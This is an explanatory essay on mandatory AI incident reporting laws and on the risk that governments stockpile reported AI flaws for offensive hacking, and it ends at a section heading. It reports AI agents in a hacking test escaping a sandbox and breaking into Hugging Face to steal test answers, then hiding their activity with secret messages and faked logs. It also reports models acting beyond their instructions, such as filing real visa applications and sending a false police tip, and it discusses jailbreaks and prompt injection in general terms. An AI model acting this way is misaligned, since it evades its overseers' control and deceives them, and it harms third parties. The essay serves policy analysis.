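# Mandatory AI incident reporting to governments and the risk that states stockpile what they learn

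## Why telling a government about an AI flaw could create a risk

AI incident reporting means telling an authority about an event in which an AI system caused harm, nearly caused harm, or escaped its developer's control. A developer has a reporting duty when a law requires it to do this within a set time. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that, as of July 2025, only China and the European Union had adopted such duties for general-purpose AI. California and New York have since passed their own laws. The laws define an AI incident differently.

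Governments want AI incident reports so they can make AI safer. But some reports describe weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet, and several of the governments receiving them also run agencies that use such weaknesses to break into computers. A law meant to make AI safer could therefore give states weaknesses to exploit. Critics say reports about ordinary software already do this in China. Whether the same will happen with AI is a newer question, and the answer depends largely on what a report contains and which office reads it.

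### What incident reporting is for

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live website of the US State Department. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form, but the copy failed to load, so it found the real one. The department processed none of the applications. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) uses the case to make the basic argument for reporting, which is that people can dismiss one strange event as an edge case, but a collection of them starts to show which controls fail repeatedly and which safeguards catch the failures.

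Most of that learning comes from events in which nobody was hurt. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. American aviation has collected reports of such near misses since 1975 through a confidential system, which has received more than two million reports. NASA runs the system because NASA does not regulate airlines. With some exceptions, the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone.

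A report can also serve as a warning, because companies' models often share weaknesses. A trick that defeats one language model's safeguards may defeat those of many others. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts it as a major benefit that reporting can quickly get information to the people who need it, including those at other companies.

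Reporting can also warn governments of emergencies. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers of the most powerful models to give the government the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find out how it fails. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) treats that duty as a way to warn the government of unexpected safety problems that bear on national security. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) proposes a compulsory scheme whose sole purpose is to counter national security threats. Because warnings must be quick, Wei and Heim suggest reporting serious incidents in phases, with a short notice soon after discovery and the details later.

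Some evidence suggests that compulsory reporting changes how companies behave. Wei and Heim cite Kesari's 2023 study of American laws that require companies to report cyber incidents to state attorneys general. Identity theft complaints fell by 10.1% on average, possibly because the laws deterred careless practices. This finding concerns data breaches and may not apply to AI.

### Incidents, flaws and capabilities

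Discussions of "incident reporting" often group together things that carry very different risks. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a US reporting hub, opens with the question of what a laboratory would do if it found that its model had a dangerous new capability, could be manipulated, or had a security hole. None of these is an incident, because nothing has happened yet.

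An AI flaw is a weakness in a model or its safeguards that someone could use to make the model misbehave, while an incident is an event. Wei and Heim make the same distinction, treating flaws as conditions that can lead to incidents once a system interacts with the outside world. Capabilities are a separate category, because a model that can design a pathogen or break into a network may be working exactly as designed.

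The visa applications were plainly an incident. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) calls this kind a "control incident", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set. These voluntary practices come from three US agencies: the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets technical standards, the National Security Agency (NSA), and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. The AI system is the source of the trouble in a control incident, whereas a cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. One event can be both, but the visa case involved no break-in.

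These distinctions matter for stockpiling because some reports would help a hacker more than others. An account of the visa applications would be almost useless to one. A report of a flaw may include step-by-step instructions for making a product misbehave. A report of a capability can be even more dangerous, since the most convincing way to prove that a model can find security holes is to list the ones it has found.

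The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, distinguishes the continuous exchange of safety knowledge from formal reporting in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Exchange usually runs in several directions and depends on trust, while formal reporting generally runs one way, from company to authority, and is usually legally required. After a company files a report, it may have no way of knowing who else reads it.

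### Vulnerabilities, exploits and fixes

Most of the vocabulary comes from software security and can be explained with an imaginary product. Suppose a company sells a program that clinics use to store X-ray images. The program asks for a password on its front page, but its developers forgot to require one when someone types in the address of an individual image. Anyone who guesses an address can see a patient's X-ray.

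That mistake is a vulnerability, a weakness in software, hardware or cryptography that an attacker could use. It is a zero-day as long as the company does not know about it and so has no fix. A short script that tries thousands of addresses and saves every image would be an exploit, a working method or program that uses the vulnerability. The fix is an update that checks the password every time, and it protects only the clinics that install it.

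Now suppose an honest researcher finds the mistake first. Publishing it immediately would warn the clinics, but it would also show thieves where to look. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the company privately and publishes after a fix is out or a deadline has passed. Many large companies pay for such tips. Dakota Cary, who studies Chinese hacking, describes the arrangement in The Record's interview *Vulnerability laws create ‘bug bounties with Chinese characteristics’*. The finder tells nobody else, and the company pays after checking and repairing the flaw.

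Practice for AI is less settled. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined AI vendors' disclosure policies and found that they covered conventional security failures most consistently, at 91%. Coverage of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that a model will read, was 71%.

A reporting duty adds a government to this arrangement. Often that government cannot repair the product, but it may still be able to help. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes that a coordinator inside the US government receive reports of dangerous AI capabilities and pass the important ones to agencies and companies that can defend against them, giving them as much time as possible before the public finds out. In one imagined case, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at cyberattacks, and the government and AI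 developers use the model's skill to protect critical infrastructure. The drawback of such a scheme is an exposure window, which is the time between a report reaching a government and the fix reaching the people who need it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend giving specific details of a vulnerability to those who can repair it before disclosing them more widely.

### One state with two jobs

Most large states want to protect their own hospitals, banks and ministries from hackers, and many also want to hack those of other countries. Both jobs need the same knowledge, and some states give them to a single agency. For example, the NSA's website (2026) lists "Cybersecurity" and "Signals Intelligence" in the same menu. Signals intelligence means collecting foreign communications, including by breaking codes.

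A government that wants a competent reader for an alarming report about AI and encryption may well send it to its codebreakers, because they know how codes break and few other people can judge whether a code is safe. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that the NSA, which reportedly examines some AI models before their release, is the only federal agency with the skill and staff to test the best models by attacking them.

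The two jobs call for opposite responses to the same report. A defender wants every clinic to install the update tomorrow, but an attacker who has been reading a foreign clinic's files loses access when that happens. The Record compares unpatched vulnerabilities to ammunition for state hackers, and notes that spy agencies and militaries spend millions of dollars and thousands of hours finding or buying them. A mandatory report could give them one without that spending or work.

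Using separate agencies does not remove the problem if they can share reports. Plans often include onward sharing, in which the authority that receives a report passes it to other agencies or states. Croxton and colleagues put their proposed hub at NIST, which has no intelligence role, but would let its staff share credible threat reports with the Department of Defense. In October 2026, according to Hoefer, the White House put the Pentagon's head of research in charge of designing a process for AI companies to report incidents. These arrangements are not evidence of misuse, but a company that knows which agency receives its report still knows little about who will eventually read it.

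### What would have to go wrong

The most serious worry is stockpiling, in which a state keeps knowledge of unfixed flaws for offensive use (spying, sabotage or attack) instead of helping to get them fixed. A compulsory report can end up in a stockpile and be worth having there only if five conditions all hold.

1. The report has usable detail. "Our X-ray program has a password problem" gives an attacker a hint. The address format and a sample script give the attacker the exploit.

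2. It arrives before the fix. If every clinic has installed the update by the time the company files, there is little left to attack. The early notice that makes reporting useful in an emergency also makes this condition more likely to hold, though a first notice can leave out the technical detail.

3. It reaches an offensive unit. The unit may sit in the agency that receives reports, or get them through onward sharing.

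4. That unit may use the flaw or keep it. A use restriction, which is a legal limit on the purposes for which a government may use a report, can forbid this. The Frontier Model Forum's members have accepted something similar among themselves: they may apply what they learn from one another only to listed purposes, all of them to do with safety and security. Some governments instead have an equities process, a procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw to its maker or keep it. Such a process can end in permission to keep it.

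5. The flaw stays useful long enough. The Record quotes a line comparing software vulnerabilities to raspberries, because they go bad fast. An update can end their value, and so can rediscovery, when someone else finds the same flaw and gets it fixed. Even so, Cary points out, a large and constantly refreshed collection lets hackers look up what works against a target's software instead of spending months developing an attack. AI flaws may keep longer than software flaws, since Wei and Heim note that failures in a model's behaviour are probabilistic and harder to repair in the model itself.

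A given report can feed a stockpile only if all five conditions hold. The conditions are not independent, because a government can control most of them. One that wanted a supply of flaws could demand full technical detail within days, send it to its hackers and place no limit on what they did with it. Only the lifetime of the flaw would then be left to chance. The risk could therefore be higher than the roughly 3% that would result if each condition had an even and independent chance of holding. A government that wanted to prevent stockpiling could write its law to block those same conditions. The following sections test each condition against the laws and what governments have done.

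### The opposite worry

Many people who work on AI incidents have the opposite concern, that governments learn too little, too late. In the United States, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) found no single federal law aimed at the developers of highly capable AI, and no broad duty to tell the public about dangerous model behaviour. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI ran a security test without enough safeguards, and its models compromised another AI company's systems. Developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed (Matias and Zhang, 2026, *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*).

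An Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company noticed in late September and told the police in early October, and the police complained of a delay of roughly two months. A law with a reporting deadline that runs from discovery would have shortened the delay very little, because the company did not know about the tip for most of that time.

Nor does a legal duty guarantee that reports will come. Bommasani and colleagues point to low compliance with compulsory reporting of bad reactions to vaccines. Kesari found that where state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies stayed silent even when the thieves had taken the key as well. Governments are not fully ready for the reports they do get, either. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which drew more than 400 participants, identified gaps in preparedness and response and named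 information sharing as an area for more work. ("SI", for "super intelligence", is the current US administration's term for AI.)

Stockpiling would make this shortage worse. If a company with customers abroad suspects that its report will help someone break into those customers' systems, it has an obvious reason to write vaguely or to delay the report until the flaw is fixed. But the shortage and the risk of stockpiling mostly concern different reports. The Philadelphia police needed to know that a tip was false, and telling them so would not have helped a hacker. The hard cases are unfixed flaws and dangerous capabilities, where early notice gives a government time to protect people and may also give it a way to attack them.

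## What makes a reported AI flaw useful to a government

A developer might have to report six kinds of information: a way around a model's safeguards, a security failure at the company, the theft of a model, loss of control of an AI agent, a newly measured dangerous capability, or a weakness that a model has found in software or cryptography. A state's hackers would want some of these far more than others, depending on whom the state could attack, how much detail the report contains and, often most importantly, how long the problem takes to fix.

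### Ways around a model's safeguards

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that block harmful questions and answers. A bypass, or "jailbreak", is a way of prompting a model to get past these safeguards. A state that learned of one could make a foreign company's model help with work it normally refuses, such as writing malicious software. The victims would mostly be third parties, not the company whose model has the flaw.

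Prompt injection is closer to an ordinary hacking tool, because an attacker can use it to make a model act against its own user. A foreign official's AI assistant might read an email containing planted instructions and forward confidential files to the sender. In both cases, a report is of little use to hackers unless it includes the technique or enough detail to reconstruct it.

Some bypasses are much more useful than others. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) points out that serious help with hacking takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with a model. If each exchange needs its own bypass, the model's work gets worse and the attacker's effort rises exponentially. OpenAI therefore worries most about universal bypasses, which work across many kinds of request.

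A draft scale from Anthropic rates bypasses that could help hackers from 0 to 4. The rating depends on how much a bypass lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic illustrates the first criterion with Log4Shell, a software flaw from December 2021. A bypass that made a model find Log4Shell would have been serious when no other tool could find it, but would score zero today because every scanner already detects the flaw.

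A bypass from June 2026 seems to have been of little use by this standard. Researchers at Amazon got Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), many weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could write the same code. One of those models, Kimi K2.7, is Chinese, so a Chinese hacker would have learned almost nothing from Amazon's report. Anthropic had a commercial interest in these findings because it wanted to sell its model again.

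Developers can often block a specific technique within days or weeks. Anthropic trained a new filter that stops Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless requests. The government lifted the controls on June 30, 18 days after imposing them.

Using a bypass on a company's hosted model also exposes spies to monitoring by the company, because they have to send their requests to its servers. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days, partly to study bypasses.

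### Break-ins and stolen models

A security failure at a developer might be a stolen employee password or a database that anyone can open. A state could use it to read customers' conversations, tamper with a product or steal a model. The targets would be the developer and its customers, which may include foreign ministries and defence contractors. The state's hackers would need to know which system is exposed and how to reach it.

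The developer can often close a reported security hole within hours or days, because it runs the servers itself and does not have to wait for customers to install an update. Other parts of the incident report may stay useful for longer. A description of how the company's network is laid out, or of which intrusions its security team failed to notice, could help with the next break-in.

The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can remove the model's safeguards and run it outside the developer's monitoring. A report that the weights were stolen does not include them, but it might describe how the thief got in, so that a second state could try the same route before the developer closes it. The report might also identify the thief. The thief's copy could be easier to steal than the original, and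 nobody can recall it even after the developer closes the route.

Outsiders can also try to reconstruct a model from its answers, which researchers call model extraction. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* found ten disclosure policies that mentioned it, nine of which accepted reports of it. Google explained in its policy that models often contain sensitive intellectual property. A report of a working extraction method would help a state copy a foreign company's product, perhaps for its own industry.

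### Agents out of control

Hackers could learn far more from a full technical record of an incident than from a short account like that of the visa applications. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report should contain when someone has attacked an agent. Their list includes the agent's messages, reasoning, memory, identity and permissions, as well as the tools it could use and those it did use. They suggest that similar descriptions could work for incidents that an agent causes.

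Investigators need much of this information to reconstruct what happened. An intelligence service would also want it because it is effectively a guide to the systems the agent could reach. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that an attacker might cause an incident at a company with a reporting duty just to force its secrets into a report. They distinguish the evidence a company should keep from the part it should disclose, but do not say where to draw the line.

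The record of an incident is most dangerous when the agent has broken into someone else's system, as OpenAI's models did at the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. A complete log of a break-in may contain everything a hacker needs to repeat it. The operator can usually stop the agent in minutes, but the vulnerability it used is in the victim's system, and the victim may not know about it yet.

Other losses of control are much less useful to hackers. OpenAI disclosed that its models had reached the public internet while outside groups, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), were testing their hacking skills. In those cases, the main thing to fix was the test environment.

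### New capabilities and the weaknesses they uncover

A capability report might describe an attack that a model can now carry out and earlier models could not. A state would learn from it that such an attack is possible, and could direct its own laboratories towards the attack or press the developer for access. A test score is enough for this, but reproducing the result would take the model itself, or details of the instructions and software that the testers used with it.

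A developer can't fix a capability the way it fixes a flaw, because nothing is broken. It can restrict access while defenders prepare, but information about the capability may soon be out of date. When Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking skills, it estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release something comparable. By early May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had beaten Mythos on a range of hacking exercises, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

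Of the six kinds, the weaknesses that a model finds are the closest to traditional ammunition. *After Mythos, US Government Weighs AI Model Regulation* (Uren, 2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser after it got access to Mythos. A state that received the list before Mozilla had fixed them all could have tried to attack Firefox users anywhere, including in allied countries, if it knew where each bug was and how to trigger it. Reports increasingly contain these details. Uren notes that Google's reward programme now puts more weight on "concrete proof of exploitability" than on written explanation.

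Software makers can usually fix a flaw in days or weeks. Flaws in cryptography take much longer to fix, because many products share the same methods and have to change together. In both cases the AI developer often cannot make the repair, because the flawed product belongs to someone else.

### How long the advantage lasts

The exposure window is simple to calculate:

exposure window = time when the fix is deployed − time when the government receives the report

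Suppose the company behind the imaginary X-ray program finds a bug on day 0. The law gives it 24 hours to report, so the government knows on day 1. The company releases an update on day 30. The exposure window is 30 − 1 = 29 days for a clinic that installs the update immediately, and 50 days for one that takes three weeks.

Three weeks is a realistic delay. According to Uren, it was the default deadline for fixing bugs in US government systems when hackers were already exploiting them, and CISA was considering cutting it to as little as three days. If the slower clinic also took only three days, its window would shrink to 32 days.

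A state cannot use all of that time. If the receiving office takes five days to pass on the report and the state's hackers need 14 more to build an exploit, they have ten days left against the quick clinic and 31 against the slow one. Ten days may still be plenty, because an intruder who gets in before the update can set up a separate way back in, which the update will not necessarily remove. After day 30, the state also competes with other attackers, who can sometimes work out an exploit by studying the security update.

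A bypass is different because a report of one can stay useful to a government after the developer blocks it. Suppose a developer reports a bypass on day 1 and blocks it on day 4, leaving a three-day window. The report has shown a government's testers roughly where the safeguard is weak, so they write 50 variations. The new filter stops 48 of them. The other two work until the developer retrains the filter on day 61, so their window is 60 days. A real filter might do better or worse. Anthropic's figure of over 99% describes the technique in Amazon's report and does not measure how many variations would get through.

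Suppose that a model finds a weakness in an encryption method that banks use, and the model's developer reports it in January. The fastest banks replace the method by October, so their exposure window is nine months, while the slowest banks' window is three years. These numbers are plausible, since Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI, which each found real weaknesses in cryptography, have brought forward the replacement in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

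If the weakness lets a state decrypt messages, fully replacing the flawed system protects only new messages. The state may have recorded earlier ones, and it can go on reading those indefinitely.

### When a report could fill a stockpile

The best flaws for a stockpile are zero-days, which the vendor doesn't know about, but a company that reports a flaw in its own product knows about it and normally has good reasons to fix it. A state can attack before the company fixes the flaw, but it cannot save the flaw for a war that may come in five years.

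The number of live flaws in a stockpile is roughly the number that arrive each month times the number of months each one lasts. A state that received ten usable reports a month would have about ten live flaws at any time if each lasted 29 days, and about 90 if each lasted nine months. A steady supply of short-lived flaws could still support frequent attacks, but the state would have to keep building new exploits.

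Some reports, such as those about flaws that are hard to fix, would keep their value for longer. Under Anthropic's draft scale, assessors can raise a bypass's rating if it exploits a fundamental ability of the model and will take a long time to patch. A flaw in a system that is slow to replace, such as the bank encryption in the example, would last even after someone had designed a perfect replacement.

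A government could also ask a company that reports a flaw to keep it secret. It might have a good reason, such as giving hospitals time to prepare before criminals learn of the problem, but secrecy would also protect the access of the government's own hackers. This matters most when the flaw is in another company's product. If an AI model finds such a flaw and the government persuades the model's developer not to tell the product's maker, the flaw remains a zero-day and the product stays exposed indefinitely.

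Flaws that affect several AI companies can last for a similar reason. Suppose one developer reports a bypass and fixes it in three days. If the same technique works on four competitors' models and nobody tells them, the state can keep using it on those models. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that organisations that receive reports of AI flaws do not share them by default, so the finder has to contact each developer. Confidentiality agreements can make this worse. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) complain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that nearly all programmes for reporting bypasses require these agreements, which may leave finders unable to tell other developers or governments.

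*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes that coordination centres send each flaw report to organisations that have subscribed to its subject. Meta could subscribe to reports about its Llama models, for instance, and government agencies to reports with consequences for cybersecurity. Warning Meta sooner would shorten the time a flaw remains exploitable. But an agency that received technical details before the fix could exploit the flaw in the meantime.

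### Whether AI flaws differ from software flaws

Researchers and companies disagree about whether AI flaws are harder to fix than software flaws. If they are, a reporting duty for AI carries more risk than one for software.

*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* describes two views on whether AI flaws differ from other security flaws. On one view, the consequences of a flaw matter more than its cause. A command that leaks private data is a security problem whether it exploits a database or a language model, so existing disclosure policies are good enough. On the other view, AI flaws are special because models follow rules learned from data, not rules that people wrote. An engineer can correct a line of faulty code, but it is less clear how to "patch" a model.

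The study examined 264 AI vendors to see which view companies take. It found that 96 (36%) had no public channel for reporting vulnerabilities, and only 48 (18%) explicitly addressed AI flaws in their policies. Most vendors therefore relied on ordinary software rules or had none. Three of the 11 policies that mentioned bypasses accepted reports of them. The figures for particular flaws come from small samples, and the policies date from August 2025 or earlier.

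These exclusions do not prove that AI flaws are unfixable, because only two vendors said that patching was impossible. One was OpenAI, which argued that model safety problems are not standalone flaws it can fix directly. Google said that fully preventing bypasses might be infeasible. Eight vendors said that the problems they excluded had too little demonstrable impact, and seven said that the model was behaving as expected.

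Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, writing that companies can usually fix a bypass once they know about it, and that some methods let defenders block a whole class of bypasses after seeing a few examples. Gleave runs a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported bypasses himself. In October 2025 he emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal bypass that had produced guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply, and even an easily fixed bypass remains usable if nobody reads the report.

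The two sides may be talking about different things. A developer can often block a particular technique quickly, as Anthropic did in June, but cannot guarantee that nobody will find another. Anthropic says that software vulnerabilities are generally easier to find and patch than bypasses, and that no model is likely to be completely resistant. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* supports this distinction. AISI found universal bypasses in every system it tested, but for two models released six months apart, finding one that gave help with biological misuse took 40 times as much expert time on one as on the other. That trend would make each bypass harder for a state to find, and so more worth taking from somebody else's report.

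Reports also differ in how much detail they give. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) argues that instead of writing that "the model was fooled", testers should state what the attacker could do, how the attacker influenced the model, how the model responded, and under what conditions others can reproduce the result. An engineer needs these details to repair the system, but most of them are also necessary for a hacker to attack it.

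Some AI weaknesses never get an entry in CVE, the standard public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026) discusses coding agents that have more authority than their tasks require. It proposes recording every affected agent, credential and computer, along with proof that someone has reduced the agent's authority. This record would help the owner check that nothing had been missed, but before the repair it would also show an intruder which agents, credentials and computers to target.

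Many real reports contain far less detail. Longpre and colleagues surveyed 12 reporting systems, whose forms had between seven and 53 fields, and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Most forms asked for a model's name but not its version or how the reporter accessed it, both of which developers need to fix the flaw. Vague reports are also less useful to spies, but vagueness is poor protection because it delays the fix and leaves users exposed for longer.

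Nobody has good figures for how long AI flaws last. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) found that AVID, a public database of AI vulnerabilities, displayed only 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports. CVE, a catalogue of software vulnerabilities, lists hundreds of thousands. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to publish how long each developer takes to fix bypasses. Those figures would show whether a window of three days or 60 is more typical. Until someone collects them, the claim that AI flaws would last longer in a stockpile than software flaws is plausible but unproven.

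### States that can find flaws themselves

A state with strong AI models may not need anyone's report. Uren describes an experiment in which Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, rediscovered bugs that Mythos had found. Provos used older commercial and open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download), run inside software that organised their work. Uren concludes that a novice with the newest model has a smaller advantage than it seems over an expert with an older one. Anthropic makes a similar point about its cryptographic findings: "American labs are not the only research labs."

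States could also search for bypasses themselves. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on powerful chips to search automatically for universal bypasses in its own models. A rich state could afford a search of that size, although it would be hard to hide on OpenAI's servers.

This only partly weakens the case that reporting duties would arm states. Provos was looking for bugs that another model had already found, which may be easier than searching a product that might contain none. A report can save even a capable state most of that search, and it could help less capable states more. OpenAI's threat assessment says that "mid-tier" states lack some of the technical skill, hardware and money for the most damaging attacks, such as breaking into power systems or international banks. A detailed report could make up for some of the missing skill, but not for the missing hardware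 or money.

China, one of the few states that require AI incident reporting, has skilled hackers and strong models, so it probably needs reports of software bugs less than a mid-tier state would. It would have more difficulty using its models to learn what foreign defenders know, such as which bugs a company has noticed and when it expects to fix them. A report from the company could contain both.

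## What AI incident laws require companies to tell governments

How much a state could learn from an AI incident report depends partly on what the law requires the company to include. Three American states require little more than a short statement of what happened. The European Union also asks for causes and failed safeguards, and China's rules for network incidents cover the attacker's route. A bill in the US Congress would also cover vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. None of these laws, nor the bill, expressly forbids a government from using a report for hacking.

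In the table, a dash marks a point that is unsettled or unconfirmed.

| Law or bill | Trigger | Deadline | Technical detail | Recipient | Onward sharing | Secrecy | Use restriction | Bar on offensive use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (duty for general-purpose models in force) | Serious incident | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | Cause, chain of events, failed safeguards | European AI Office; national authorities | Foreign regulators with a confidentiality agreement | Confidential | Authorities may request only what they strictly need | None express |
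| California SB 53 (in force) | Critical safety incident | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Short, plain statement | Office of Emergency Services | Legislature, governor, state agencies, federal government | Exempt from public-records law | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours | Short, plain statement | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Other government bodies, at the office's discretion | Shared reports exempt from public-records law | None in the sharing clause | None in the sharing clause |
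| Illinois SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | Same as California | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Short, plain statement | Emergency management agency; attorney general | Legislature, governor, state agencies, federal government | Exempt from public-records law | None | None |
| China's cybersecurity incident measures (in force) | Network incident above a set severity | 1 to 4 hours for most companies | Suspected cause, attack path, vulnerabilities | Internet regulator, or sector regulator and police | National regulator, other departments | Officials must protect trade secrets | Cybersecurity purposes only | None express |
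| Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities | 7 days | Known attack vectors and vulnerabilities | Secretary of Commerce | Other agencies, including intelligence | Exempt from public-records laws | No use against the developer | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Critical safety incident, often without harm | 72 hours | Very little; regulators could add more | Commerce Department | — | Confidential channel | — | — |
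| Defense Department program (proposal) | Incidents and weaknesses in the department's AI | — | — | Official chosen by the Secretary of Defense | Lessons learned | Procedures for sensitive information | Limited protection for people who report | — |

### Three states with one definition

The three state laws cover developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, which today means a handful of large companies. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that all three define a "critical safety incident" identically. In the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, any one of four events qualifies:

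1. Someone accesses, alters or steals a model's weights without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour, and must show a materially increased catastrophic risk.

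A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

This definition leaves out most of what a state's hackers would want. If someone stole a model's weights, the company would have to report it under the first category only if somebody was hurt. A new bypass does not count by itself, and neither does the discovery that a model can hack into banks.

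When an incident qualifies, the report is short. According to Counsel Stack's copy of the California statute, the state's reporting form covers the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* lists the same four items for New York. The company can choose to add details later.

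The states differ more on deadlines. New York's governor signed the final version of its law on March 27, 2026, giving companies 72 hours to report, while California gives them 15 days (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Illinois followed on July 6, also with a 72-hour deadline. A large developer that fails to report there could pay up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

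California and Illinois officials may send incident reports to the federal government, but they must first "strongly consider" risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. Neither state's law limits which federal agency may read the report or what the agency may do with it. New York's office can pass reports to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, according to the State Senate's text.

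Large developers must also send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, every three months or on another agreed schedule. They file it through a confidential portal on the web page of the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which is part of Cal OES, the governor's emergency office. These summaries may be more sensitive than the incident reports, since one could reveal that an unreleased model has become good at hacking. The sharing clauses in California and Illinois do not mention these summaries, but New York's does. Arnold and Llerena regret that some states restrict sharing, because the federal government has more expertise and usually leads on national security. Those restrictions also make it harder for a summary to reach an offensive cyber unit.

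The state laws also avoid regulating what federal agencies do with AI. Illinois excludes "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and a California Assembly analysis describes the same exemption in SB 53. If the NSA lawfully used a model in a hacking operation, the developer would not have to treat the resulting danger as a catastrophic risk. The exemption gives agencies no reason to expect state interference, though it does not authorise them to exploit incident reports.

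### The Hugging Face breach

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, could hack. The testers turned off the models' safety filters and confined the models to a sandbox, a computing environment isolated from the internet. Agents built on the models escaped by using a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's developer. They then broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test, as far as anyone knows without being told to.

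According to Mission Local, about 1,200 agents found a message board and used it to communicate, and 700 joined the attack. The AI Incident Database links to press reports of other victims, including a customer of the technology company Modal Labs. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI announced on July 21 that its models were responsible.

Of the three state laws, only California's was in force at the time. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the state's emergency office said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The first three categories did not apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth, which has three parts, is harder to rule out.

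The first is whether the agents used deception against OpenAI to get around its controls or monitoring. Writing in July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of the incident. Mission Local reports that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log that the developer relies on looks very much like deception. Snow testified before these findings came out.

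The incident must also have happened outside a test designed to bring out the behaviour. OpenAI was testing hacking skills, but in a closed environment and without planning an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena think this requirement is arguably met.

They think the last part, a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest. The breach caused limited financial harm and came nowhere near mass death. But the agents carried out a cyberattack without human supervision and escaped their developer's control, which are two of the routes to catastrophe that the laws list. The public facts support requiring a report more strongly than Snow's answer suggests, but the case is not clear-cut.

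Officials in New York and Illinois would face the same question, because their laws use the same definition, but they might answer it differently. The deadline would also change. If OpenAI had first learned enough on July 16 to report the incident, its report would have been due by July 19 in New York and Illinois, but not until July 31 in California, ten days after OpenAI told the public.

An adequate report to any of the three could have consisted of the date and these three sentences: "AI agents in an internal test hid their activity, left the test environment and broke into another company's systems. The incident qualifies because the agents deceived us in a way that shows increased catastrophic risk. It involved internal use of a frontier model."

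A spy would have learned less from that report than from newspaper coverage. The report does not identify the zero-day, explain how the agents entered Hugging Face, or describe the other systems they reached.

### What a short report leaves out

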